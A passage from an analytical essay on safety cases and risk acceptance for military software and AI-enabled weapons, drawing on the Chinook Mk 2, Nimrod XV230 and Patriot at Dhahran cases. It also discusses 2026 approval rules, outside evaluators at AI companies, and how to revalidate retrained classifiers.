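| The classifier labels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile | 3,000 recorded flights from the region, none mislabelled |
| When the classifier is wrong, a separate interlock blocks the launch at least 99 times in 100 | 300 trials with wrong labels, all blocked |
| When both are wrong, the operator refuses to fire at least nine times in ten | 30 exercises in which nobody warned the operator, all refused |
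| The test conditions match the conditions of use | Written limits on the region, the aircraft types and the crew's qualifications |

By the rule of three, each of the first three rows supports its own figure with 95% confidence. The figures multiply to one in a million, and testing them separately takes 3,330 trials instead of three million. The multiplication is valid even if the safeguards tend to fail together, as long as the testers try each safeguard on cases the earlier ones got wrong. Confidence in all three figures at once is lower, but at least 85%.

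A good reviewer would start with the second row. The classifier made no mistakes in 3,000 flights, so the testers had no real mistakes to try on the interlock and must have invented them. If they invented jets with working transponders, an interlock that checks for IFF replies would block every launch, and the trials would not show how it handles a jet like the Tornado. The reviewer would also ask whether the operators in the exercises had guessed that something would go wrong. For the first row, a method such as AMLAS gives the reviewer a record of where the data came from and why the developers thought it was enough.

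The accepting official needs to know how many friendly aircraft will pass the unit. In a war with as many encounters as 2003, a one-in-a-million risk per encounter would still mean two or three shootdowns. If the unit guards one site for six months and 20,000 friendly aircraft pass, the chance of a shootdown is about 2%. The official might reasonably accept the weapon's risk at the single site but not in the larger war.

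Leveson, who developed STPA, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that engineers should instead look for ways it is unsafe. This is a real weakness of safety cases, but people can also complete a list of tasks without looking very hard for trouble, and a written argument at least gives a sceptic specific claims to challenge.

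### Who accepts which risk

Pentagon acquisition rules assign each level of risk to an official:

| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official | Yes |
| Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No |

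In November 2025 the Pentagon began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more freedom to trade cost, schedule and performance against each other. Presumably these executives now decide whether to accept risks rated Serious.

The acquisition executive should decide whether to accept the risk of a neural network with software criticality index 1, because its missing code-level tasks count as a High risk. But a program can keep decisions at a lower level through how it divides its hazards. Suppose a weapon has two hazards that could kill someone, each with a probability of 0.9 in a million. Both are "improbable" and therefore Medium, so the program manager can accept them. If the engineers had recorded them as one hazard, its probability would be 1.8 in a million, which is too high to count as improbable. The risk would then be Serious, and a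 more senior official would have to accept it.

All three officials are also responsible for delivering equipment. This makes sense because someone responsible only for safety could refuse everything without facing any consequences. But it means that the independence has to come from the reviewers, and that what happens when they say no matters a lot.

### The Chinook Mk 2: a refusal that was only advice

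In 1990 Britain's Ministry of Defence hired Boeing to upgrade 32 Chinook helicopters to the Mk 2 standard for £143 million. The Mk 2 had a computer system called FADEC (full authority digital electronic control), which controlled how much fuel each engine received. Its primary and backup programs totalled 16,254 lines of code.

The ministry's test centre at Boscombe Down wanted to verify this code by static analysis, and the software company EDS-Scicon began the work in 1993. According to the National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000), the analysis accounted for about a tenth of a trials programme that cost some £1 million. That is roughly £100,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the upgrade. EDS-Scicon stopped after covering less than a fifth of the code.

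Published counts of what EDS found differ, mostly because they count different things. Defence minister John Spellar gave Parliament one set of figures, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 November 1997 vol 301 cc151-3W* (1997). Others come from EDS's own report, as described in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2's safety-critical backup system was faulty* and *Chinook Mk2* (2010). EDS sorted anomalies into four categories, with category 1 the most significant.

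| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17% or 18% | Share of the code reviewed | Hansard; National Audit Office |
| 485 | All observations, including minor ones | Hansard |
| 249 | Category 1 and 2 anomalies in code and documents | Computer Weekly |
| 175 | 21 in category 1 and 154 in category 2, apparently in the code | National Audit Office |
| 74 | 35 in category 1 and 39 in category 2, in the documents | Computer Weekly |

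The auditors say their figure of 175 covers the software's structure and documentation. But 175 and 74 add up to 249, so the 175 probably leaves out the faults in the documents, which EDS counted separately. Either way, EDS thought well-developed software should have almost no category 1 anomalies and only a few in category 2.

Spellar told Parliament that none of the 485 observations "was considered safety critical" and that most concerned the documentation. He did not say who had made that judgment. The audit office reports that the equipment's design authority, the company responsible for the design, reviewed the anomalies and found them undesirable but no threat to airworthiness. EDS was less satisfied. Its main worry about the backup program was that the code relied on an undocumented feature of the processor, so it might work on the existing chips but fail if the manufacturer changed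 how it made them. EDS also warned that people reviewing hundreds of anomalies tend to lower their standards for what is acceptable.

Accounts of why the work stopped differ too. Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* attributes this to the number of anomalies. The audit office says that the way the software was written made it unsuitable for full static analysis, and that the ministry then ended the contract because only Boscombe Down's internal policy required the technique, not any defence standard. These explanations are compatible, but the ministry's reason is a poor one. Code that a reviewer can't analyse this way may still be safe, but the reviewer loses one of the main ways to check.

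In October 1993 Boscombe Down told the ministry that it could not recommend releasing the Mk 2 for service. It cited the "unquantifiable risk associated with the unverifiable nature of the FADEC software" and called a rewrite essential. It also suggested precautions in case the RAF had to fly the helicopter anyway. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) reports that on 9 November the responsible official, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release that made those precautions compulsory.

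The main precaution was a weight limit of 18,000 kilograms, below which a Chinook can fly normally on one engine. Crews also had to make extra checks before take-off and to land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup program by itself. The weight limit was a sensible response to a fault that stops one engine, but it offered less protection against a fault that affects both, which was possible because both engines depended on the same software. The release also warned crews that the "Engine Fail" light could come on falsely and should go out after 12 seconds. Most of these measures belong in the last group in MIL-STD-882E's order of preference, procedures and training.

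The ministry later told Parliament that Boscombe Down had "no executive role" in airworthiness decisions and was there to give advice. That was correct, and an official who had to follow every adviser would not be the one accepting the risk. But the ministry had weighed the judgement of its independent testers against that of the manufacturers, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. In 2000 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticized it for putting the Mk 2 into squadron service without a software rewrite or full independent assurance.

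Spellar said that by November 1997, crews and engineers had filed 70 incident reports on FADEC in the Mk 2. The ministry attributed 36 of them to faults in the system, including 17 in the software. The manufacturer corrected some of the anomalies, and the Mk 2 received its full release in September 1998. The audit office noted that the upgrade had arrived on time and under budget.

### The Mull of Kintyre crash

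On 2 June 1994, Chinook Mk 2 ZD576 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all four crew members and 25 passengers, most of them senior police, army and intelligence staff from Northern Ireland. That day, an internal ministry letter had urged "in the strongest possible terms" that operational Chinook flights stop until someone dealt with the FADEC problems.

The cause of the crash is unproven. The helicopter carried no voice or data recorder, and fire badly damaged the wreckage. The civilian accident investigator found signs that both engines were working normally at impact, and no evidence of a fault that could have contributed, except possibly in the radar altimeter. But he couldn't verify that the aircraft had been serviceable. He told Philip and colleagues that he would probably have found evidence of any malfunction, though he could not be certain. This is some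 evidence against a FADEC failure, but it falls well short of ruling one out, particularly because FADEC had failed to detect its own fault in three earlier incidents.

The RAF's board of inquiry thought the most probable explanation was that the crew had chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground, but could not determine a definite cause and did not find the pilots negligent. Two senior officers then reviewed the report and found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree". RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The Public Accounts Committee pointed out that the reviewing officers were also responsible for keeping the Mk 2 in operation, and questioned how objective they could appear.

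Philip and colleagues recommended in 2011 that the ministry set aside the finding against the pilots and consider apologizing to their families. They concluded that the evidence left room for doubt and agreed with the original board that nobody could positively establish the cause. Their task was to examine the finding, so they did not settle whether the RAF should have been flying the Mk 2.

That dispute continues. Sir Liam Fox, who commissioned the review as defence secretary, said in June 2026 that the ministry might have misled the review and withheld warnings about airworthiness, according to Channel 4 News' *Chinook crash*. The families had filed for judicial review in September 2025, and the ministry declined to comment on the issues in the claim. In September 2026 the families were still asking for an independent review of the crash, according to *Chinook families urge Labour MPs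 at party conference to press PM* (Baker, 2026).

### Nimrod XV230: a safety case that nobody checked

The ministry overruled the Chinook's independent testers, who had done their job, whereas the independent adviser on the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, barely reviewed its safety case.

Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot air pipe next to a fuel tank. No software was at fault, and the danger had been there for decades. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew up between 2002 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

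*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found failures at every stage. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and both groups included the fire hazard from the hot pipe. When it handed over its work in 2004, it gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the job was finished. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

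The people involved in the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to write down what they already knew. A lack of money or paperwork was hardly the problem, since the consultants' fees for a second version came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A reviewer who had asked for a list of open hazards would have quickly found what the safety case was missing.

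Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would think about danger from the first page. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the qualities he asked for, including that a case be succinct, proportionate and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who run the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) reminded a nuclear industry audience that he had also wanted the ministry to discourage the constant use of PowerPoint.

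The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, and it became part of a wider Defence Safety Authority in 2015. The MAA writes the airworthiness rules, certifies new types of military aircraft and audits the organizations that run them. It is part of the ministry but sits outside the project teams and front-line commands. Named senior officers called *duty holders* are now personally accountable for the risk to life in their aircraft. They must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than the benefit is worth. The American rules have no close equivalent to this requirement, so an official may accept a High risk without showing that it could not reasonably have been reduced.

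A duty holder in 1993 could still have decided to fly the Chinook against Boscombe Down's advice, but he would have had to defend that decision to a regulator who was not responsible for delivering the helicopter.

### The rules for autonomous and AI-enabled systems

The United States requires further approval for weapons with autonomous functions under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Britain requires further approval for military uses of AI under the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024).

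| | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, with or without AI | AI throughout British defence, armed or not |
| Evidence | Verification, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, an understandable operator display, training and procedures, a legal review | An assessment of ethical risk, and records of the requirements, data, model development, testing and use |
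| Who signs before development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Depends on the ethical risk, up to ministers in the most serious cases |
| Who signs before fielding | The same, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research | As above; duty holders or their equivalents still accept the safety risk |

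The American tests must also show that the weapon stays within the commander's limits on time and area, and that it stops or requests operator input when it can't. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In Britain, each major defence organization must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

Neither document sets an acceptable error rate or a required number of trials. Both specify who must be convinced and let those people decide what would convince them. The model case above would be relevant evidence for a learned classifier under either set of rules, but neither set would settle whether one in a million was good enough.

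The 2023 edition of the directive is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to help programs through them. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September, but there was no public sign of it by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

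People also disagree about what the update should change. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that finds, selects and assigns targets. On that view, a system like Maven could need senior approval even though it doesn't fire weapons. Tan prefers to keep the directive's structure and tighten its terms, because officials who use "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably may overlook dangers when they deploy a weapon. The wider definition is consistent with the control categories, which show that advice can be as dangerous as a command. But it would also give three very senior officials many more systems to review, and they might read each case too carelessly, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod's.

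### The argument over speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Its central argument is that adopting AI too slowly is now more dangerous than adopting systems that are imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions. The strategy lists testing and certification among the processes that delay new technology, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release.

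Other orders followed. In June, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that Trump had directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo that made officials report any refusal as a "risk of inaction" came in November.

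The case for fielding weapons quickly is stronger than safety engineers sometimes admit. Soldiers who go without a weapon while it is held back bear a risk that never appears in its hazard record. Even the Chinook gives this view some support. The ministry did pay to have the FADEC software documented again so that testers could analyse it, but that work took until 1996, and waiting for it would have kept the Mk 2 out of service for more than two years.

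The strategy required officials to write AI contracts that let the military put a model to any lawful use. Anthropic, a supplier and one of the strategy's critics, refused to drop its restriction on fully autonomous weapons. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon held that the government, not a contractor, decides how to use what it buys. Both points can be true, because a use may be lawful and still lack the evidence that a safety case would need.

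Other critics object to weakening the reviewers, as Warren and Norcross did over the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. Programs can speed up approval without lowering the standard by starting the review earlier, automating tests or paying for more reviewers. Removing reviewers also saves time, but the official who signs then knows less about the risk. A 30-day limit may be enough for office software that drafts letters, but it is particularly hard to reconcile with a safety case for a weapon.

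An approval with limits is often the best compromise. The Chinook's weight limit cut its carrying capacity to 26.5% below the requirement, but 90% of operations fell within the limit. A program could treat a learned classifier the same way and release it first for one region, or with the automatic mode locked. But the limits have to address the actual doubt. British testers reported that the radio in the Sea King Mk 3a rescue helicopter picked up interference, and officials passed the aircraft as fit for use with a recommendation to fix the radio later. The audit office found that the interference became the main constraint on the aircraft's flight safety in service.

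### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Civilian AI companies face a similar problem, because the people who want to release a model also control most of the evidence about it. Late in 2026, two of these companies gave outsiders much closer access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for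 delays.

| Reviewer | Who it works for | Power over approval | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boscombe Down, 1993 | The ministry that was buying the helicopter | Advice only | The ministry controlled its reports |
| The Pentagon's testing office | The Defense Secretary, with reports to Congress | Full production of a major weapon must wait for its report | The law requires an unclassified annual report |
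| METR at Anthropic | An outside nonprofit | Apparently none | Narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four outside organizations | Apparently none | Redactions and requests for delay |

The company evaluators are in some ways more independent than Boscombe Down was. They belong to separate organizations and can publish their findings without waiting for a parliamentary committee to ask. Six people with employee-like access should also learn much more than an adviser who attends a handover meeting.

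METR's position at Anthropic is weaker than a bank examiner's, however. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop, and the bank can't end the arrangement. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and the company could presumably withdraw the invitation, although doing so publicly would be embarrassing. The Pentagon's testing office is established by law, which didn't prevent it from losing most of its staff but did oblige Hegseth to keep it open.

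Publication also matters less if nobody has to act on it. In the military system, at least in principle, a named official must respond to a reviewer's warning by fixing the problem or signing to accept the risk. An AI company could adopt that rule fairly easily by naming the executive who accepts the risk from each unresolved finding before a release.

The effect of the limits on publication depends on how narrowly the companies apply them. Redaction is reasonable for a working method of attack or a customer's data. The difficult cases are faults in proprietary code or training, where the confidential detail is also the safety finding. EDS's report on the Chinook software was also confidential, and the audit office published counts of the most serious anomalies in 2000, about six years after the Mk 2 entered service.

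## Keeping an approval valid after updates, retraining and changes of use

An official who accepts a weapon's remaining risk accepts it for one version of the software under stated operating conditions. Both tend to change as programmers fix faults, developers retrain networks, and crews take the weapon to new regions or use it for new tasks. The evidence behind the approval covers the old version in its old use, so someone has to work out how much of that evidence still applies.

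### The procedure for a change

In the earlier example, an imaginary ship's combat computer discarded a friendly IFF reply if it arrived more than 300 metres from the matching radar track, which left fast jets marked "unknown". The obvious fix, raising the limit to 600 metres, changes one number, but engineers would still go through four steps.

They begin with an *impact analysis*, using the traceability record to find everything that depends on the number. The code that labels tracks uses it, and so might the interlock that blocks launches at friendly aircraft and the program that sends tracks to other ships.

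Next, they review the hazards again. With the wider limit, the software could assign a friendly jet's reply to an enemy missile flying 500 metres behind it, and the ship would hold its fire. The fix makes this mishap more likely while reducing the risk of the one it was meant to prevent.

The team then runs *regression tests*, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything that used to work. It also needs a new test with two objects close together, because the earlier tests may never have covered that case.

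Finally, an official accepts the risk of the new version. If the contract includes Task 304 of MIL-STD-882E, the contractor assesses how each proposed change would affect safety and warns the program manager if the change would make the system less safe.

A change of use should go through the same steps, but it is much easier to miss. A programmer has to ask permission to alter approved code, and the request starts the process. Nobody files a request when a crew changes how it uses a system, for example by leaving a computer running for four days.

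### The Dhahran failure

That is roughly what happened at Dhahran in February 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to track the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The rounding error described earlier was the technical cause. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) also shows how a new use made the error dangerous and how the Army came close to preventing the deaths.

In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), as one third is in decimal. Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the fraction short, and the audit's figures match a cut after 23 binary places. The error grew with every tenth of a second the clock counted and reached about a third of a second after 100 hours.

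The software used the time to predict where a target would appear next. It then looked only inside a small window around that point, called the *range gate*, and ignored everything outside. As the clock error grew, the gate moved away from the target:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
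| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The last column extends a measurement from Israeli batteries, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. By this arithmetic, the battery at Dhahran had been unable to track a Scud for more than three days before one arrived. (The distances assume a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

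The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour, and expected each battery to operate in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. If "a few" means four, the clock error would reach 0.014 seconds, and such a target would move about nine metres in that time. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions. The one at Dhahran ran 25 times as long, against a missile 2.5 times as fast, so the same code produced a position error about 60 times as large. The change in use therefore mattered at least as much as the bad arithmetic.

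An update may also have contributed. When software subtracts one time from another, a clock error should mostly cancel out because both times are wrong by nearly the same amount. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel wrote in SIAM News in 1992 that the error did not cancel because the software subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. He said programmers had added a more accurate conversion to cope with fast missiles but had not put it everywhere the program needed it. The audit does not mention this. If Skeel is right, an impact analysis that listed every place where the program converted time could have prevented the failure.

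The Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought it unusual that the Israelis ran the system for eight hours at a time, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. They did not say how long was too long, because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

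They could have worked out the limit with simple arithmetic, since a gate that shifts 20% in eight hours shifts 50% in 20. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the gate close to its target, and the restarts would have taken less than 20 minutes in total over the 100 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the time it took to arrange wartime transport.

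The office did the programming quickly, but it never used the Israeli data to work out what crews should do until the new version arrived. A revised operating limit can be sent by radio before new software can be flown out.

### Ding's theory and its rivals

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, uses Dhahran to introduce a broader argument, that military software accidents often begin with a development process that hears from operators too late. He contrasts this with two older theories:

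| Theory | Why accidents happen | When the most important decisions occur |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The system is so complex, and its parts affect each other so quickly, that small faults combine in ways nobody foresees | In the design and in running the system after fielding |
| High reliability organizations | The organization fails to train people, defer to experts or learn from mistakes | After fielding |
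| Software development lifecycle (Ding) | Developers learn what operators need when it is too late to change the design | When officials write the contract and requirements, often a decade or more earlier |

Ding mainly criticizes the *waterfall* model, in which a contractor finishes the requirements, then the design, then the code, and operators try the result near the end. He expects this approach to produce confusing displays and controls, to let developers miss hazards that a user would have pointed out, and to leave known faults in place because fixing them has become too expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70% to 90% of the safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

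Ding's best new evidence concerns the *Vincennes*. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He told Ding that in the mid-1970s he had pressed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and had ended up screaming at his boss about it. He also said that the Navy's reviewers discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked for almost the same display. This is Jaffe's own recollection. It fits the theory well, except that RCA did hear from someone with operational experience while the design could still be changed, and rejected his advice.

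Ding's naval example is the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Investigators found that the ship's touch-screen steering and thrust controls had made the crew's errors more likely. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, which it could have learned by asking them before it bought the system.

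Ding's example of a success comes from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant user feedback. The operation grew to 2,627 flights, more than the tool could handle, and the tool began to fail intermittently. The team tested several fixes in a separate copy of the system while liaison officers talked to users, and had the fixes in place within 12 hours.

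The Kabul case shows that such a team can repair software quickly under pressure. It is weak evidence that the method prevents accidents, because it covers one mission and offers no comparison with conventionally developed software. Ding notes that the stakes were also lower. A mistake might have sent an aircraft off without a tanker to refuel it, forcing it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He adds that continuous updates may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

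Dhahran only partly fits Ding's theory. Ding argues convincingly that the accident was not "normal", because specialists understood the fault and had a fix. His claim that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it is harder to accept, because the Patriot office was part of the Army and users had clearly warned it two weeks earlier. An organization devoted to learning from failures would have responded to that warning by limiting how long the system could run continuously.

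By then the office could update Patriot's software quickly. It wrote and released its correction in five days and changed the software six times during the conflict. The problem was that its officials did not know how American crews used the system, which is Ding's central point. Faster updates would not have given them that knowledge, and on Skeel's account a hurried update had helped to cause the failure.

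### Frequent updates and a fixed version

Ding wants software that developers can keep improving, while a certifier needs a version that stays unchanged long enough to test. The model safety case described earlier relied on 3,000 recorded flights, 300 interlock trials and 30 exercises with operators. If the team released a new version every two weeks and repeated all of this testing each time, it would need 780 operator exercises a year. A computer can replay the recorded flights overnight, but the exercises take crews away from other duties, and a team short of time would probably start reusing old results.

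Developers can avoid much of the conflict by doing most of their iterating before approval. Operators could try a new prototype every week and report problems with the displays, and the team could then freeze one version for the certifier. A different decision in the 1970s would have fixed Jaffe's display without any updates in service.

After fielding, the team can separate the parts that change often from those that can launch a weapon. A planning tool or a map display can change every two weeks if engineers have shown that it can't affect the firing interlock. Similarly, the X-62A test team changed the experimental software often, within limits that the aircraft enforced. This separation doesn't help with a learned classifier whose output goes straight to the firing decision, and the Army may want to retrain such a classifier whenever the enemy fields a new missile.

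### Why retraining is harder to review

When a programmer changes ten lines of code, a reviewer can compare the two versions, see that the rest is identical, and trace what depends on those ten lines. Retraining a network usually changes nearly all of its weights by small amounts, so a reviewer learns almost nothing about its behaviour from comparing the old weights with the new ones.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a very simple classifier learns to distinguish aircraft from missiles using only their speed. In training, it calculates the average speed of each group and sets a threshold halfway between the two. The aircraft average 250 metres per second and the missiles 950, so it classifies anything faster than 600 as a missile.

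The enemy starts using slow attack drones that fly at 150 metres per second. Without changing the jet data, developers add drone examples, correctly labelled "missile", until they make up a quarter of the missile data. The missile average falls to 750 and the dividing line to 500. The retrained classifier still labels the drones as aircraft, because 150 is well below 500. But a friendly jet at 550 metres per second, which it used to label correctly, is now labelled a missile.

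A neural network is much more flexible and would probably learn to recognize the drones. But it has the same weakness in a less obvious form, because the weights it adjusts for drones also help determine its answers for jets. Training also involves chance, so unless developers control the random starting weights and the order of the examples, training twice on the same data can produce networks that make different mistakes.

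An overall accuracy score can hide new errors introduced by an update. Suppose the old and new versions each mislabel 100 of the same 10,000 friendly tracks, but only 40 of the errors are the same. The new version has corrected 60 errors and introduced 60 others, while its accuracy remains 99%. If the new errors all involve jets returning to one airfield, the update may be much more dangerous than the version it replaced.

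Reviewers should therefore compare the versions track by track. The new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose long service has shown that the old version errs less than once in a million tracks. If the two versions agree on 3,000 recorded tracks, the rule of three shows only that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000, so the old record adds almost no assurance about the new version. If they agree on three million, they disagree on fewer than one in a million, and the new version errs on fewer than about two in a million.

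This comparison takes less work than it sounds, because people need to examine and label only the tracks on which the versions disagree. There should be some disagreements, since the developers retrained the network to change its behaviour, and it is reassuring if they all involve the new drones. The method still requires millions of recordings that resemble the conditions of use. Otherwise, distribution shift will undermine it.

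### Change plans, test suites and staged release

A regulator can avoid a full approval for every retraining by approving the plan for it in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. Under guidance the agency finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

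A plan for an air defence classifier might let the program add recordings from the same type of radar, but not add a new sensor or let the classifier trigger a launch. It could require a person to examine every friendly track on which the old and new versions disagree. Any change outside the plan would go back to the accepting official. There seems to be little public evidence yet on whether medical updates made under such plans are as safe as those reviewed one at a time. The approach also depends on foreseeing changes, and the Patriot office did not foresee something as simple as crews leaving the system on.

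A fixed set of tests makes versions easy to compare, but a pass becomes weaker evidence as developers test more versions against it. Suppose a network must label 300 friendly tracks without an error. A network with a true error rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time. If the team retrains it 20 times, and each version has the same error rate but makes independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team would then submit that version with a perfect score. An assessor can reduce this problem by keeping the test tracks secret, replacing them from time to time, and asking how many versions failed before this one passed.

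In a staged release, the new version first runs beside the old one without controlling anything, then goes to a single unit, and finally to everyone. Kessel Run's separate copy served as a first stage and is the closest thing to a published military result on staged release. Staging limits the harm from a bad update but provides little evidence about rare errors. If one battery had observed every coalition flight for a week in 2003, it would have had about 9,800 encounters. A week without an error would have ruled out only error rates above about one in 3,300 encounters.

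Delaying an update can also put people at risk. At Dhahran the danger came from the old version, and a cautious rollout would have left more batteries running it for longer. A program can allow for this by placing temporary limits on the version still in use during each staged release.

A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon set requirements for "rapid revalidation" of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The draft's summary does not specify what evidence this would require.

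### Recording and reporting what goes wrong

None of these methods works unless developers find out what happens in the field. Patriot had no built-in data recorder in 1991. Portable recorders existed, but American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. They had reason to worry, since connecting new equipment to an approved weapon is itself a change. Israeli commanders did use the recorders, and their data provided the only precise warning before Dhahran. It would have been safer to test a recorder with the system before the war and approve the two together.

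For a learned component, the record has to include the software version and the sensor data as well as the label on the screen. Without the sensor data, engineers can't run the same event through a retrained network to see whether it would make the same mistake.

Individual records are of limited use if nobody collects them. In 2003, Patriot units in different areas did not tell each other about the anomalies on their screens. The House committee's draft would create a central Defense Department programme, under a designated official, to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, and behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Near misses, the last category, matter most for prevention because they are usually more common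 than accidents.

The programme would include a way to get logs and model information, and the official would sort reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For the most serious reports, the department would have to confirm that corrective measures were in place before anyone kept using the system. Applied to Dhahran, such a rule would at least have forced someone to write a specific order. It would not necessarily have shut Patriot down for ten days, because an order to restart every eight hours could have counted as a corrective measure.

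The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), notes that no federal programme now monitors AI incidents comprehensively. It calls the draft's definitions extremely broad and suggests that contractors may become reluctant to share unfinished models. Wiley also points to a gap in the protection for people who report problems. The department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone", but it might still be able to act on what the report revealed. Wiley advises government contractors and is naturally concerned for them, but people on a ship or in a battery could also worry about reporting their own mistakes.

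The programme has not become law. The House included it in the defence bill it passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, which CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* attributes to opposition over the war with Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a text that only a Senate committee had approved. By early December there was no public sign of a final bill. A separate bipartisan Senate proposal would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

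On 6 December, two days after the F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace the term "friendly fire". He defined the new term as friendly units engaging American or allied forces. According to Frank, in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, Parnell argued that there is nothing friendly about such incidents and that troops deserve accurate terms.

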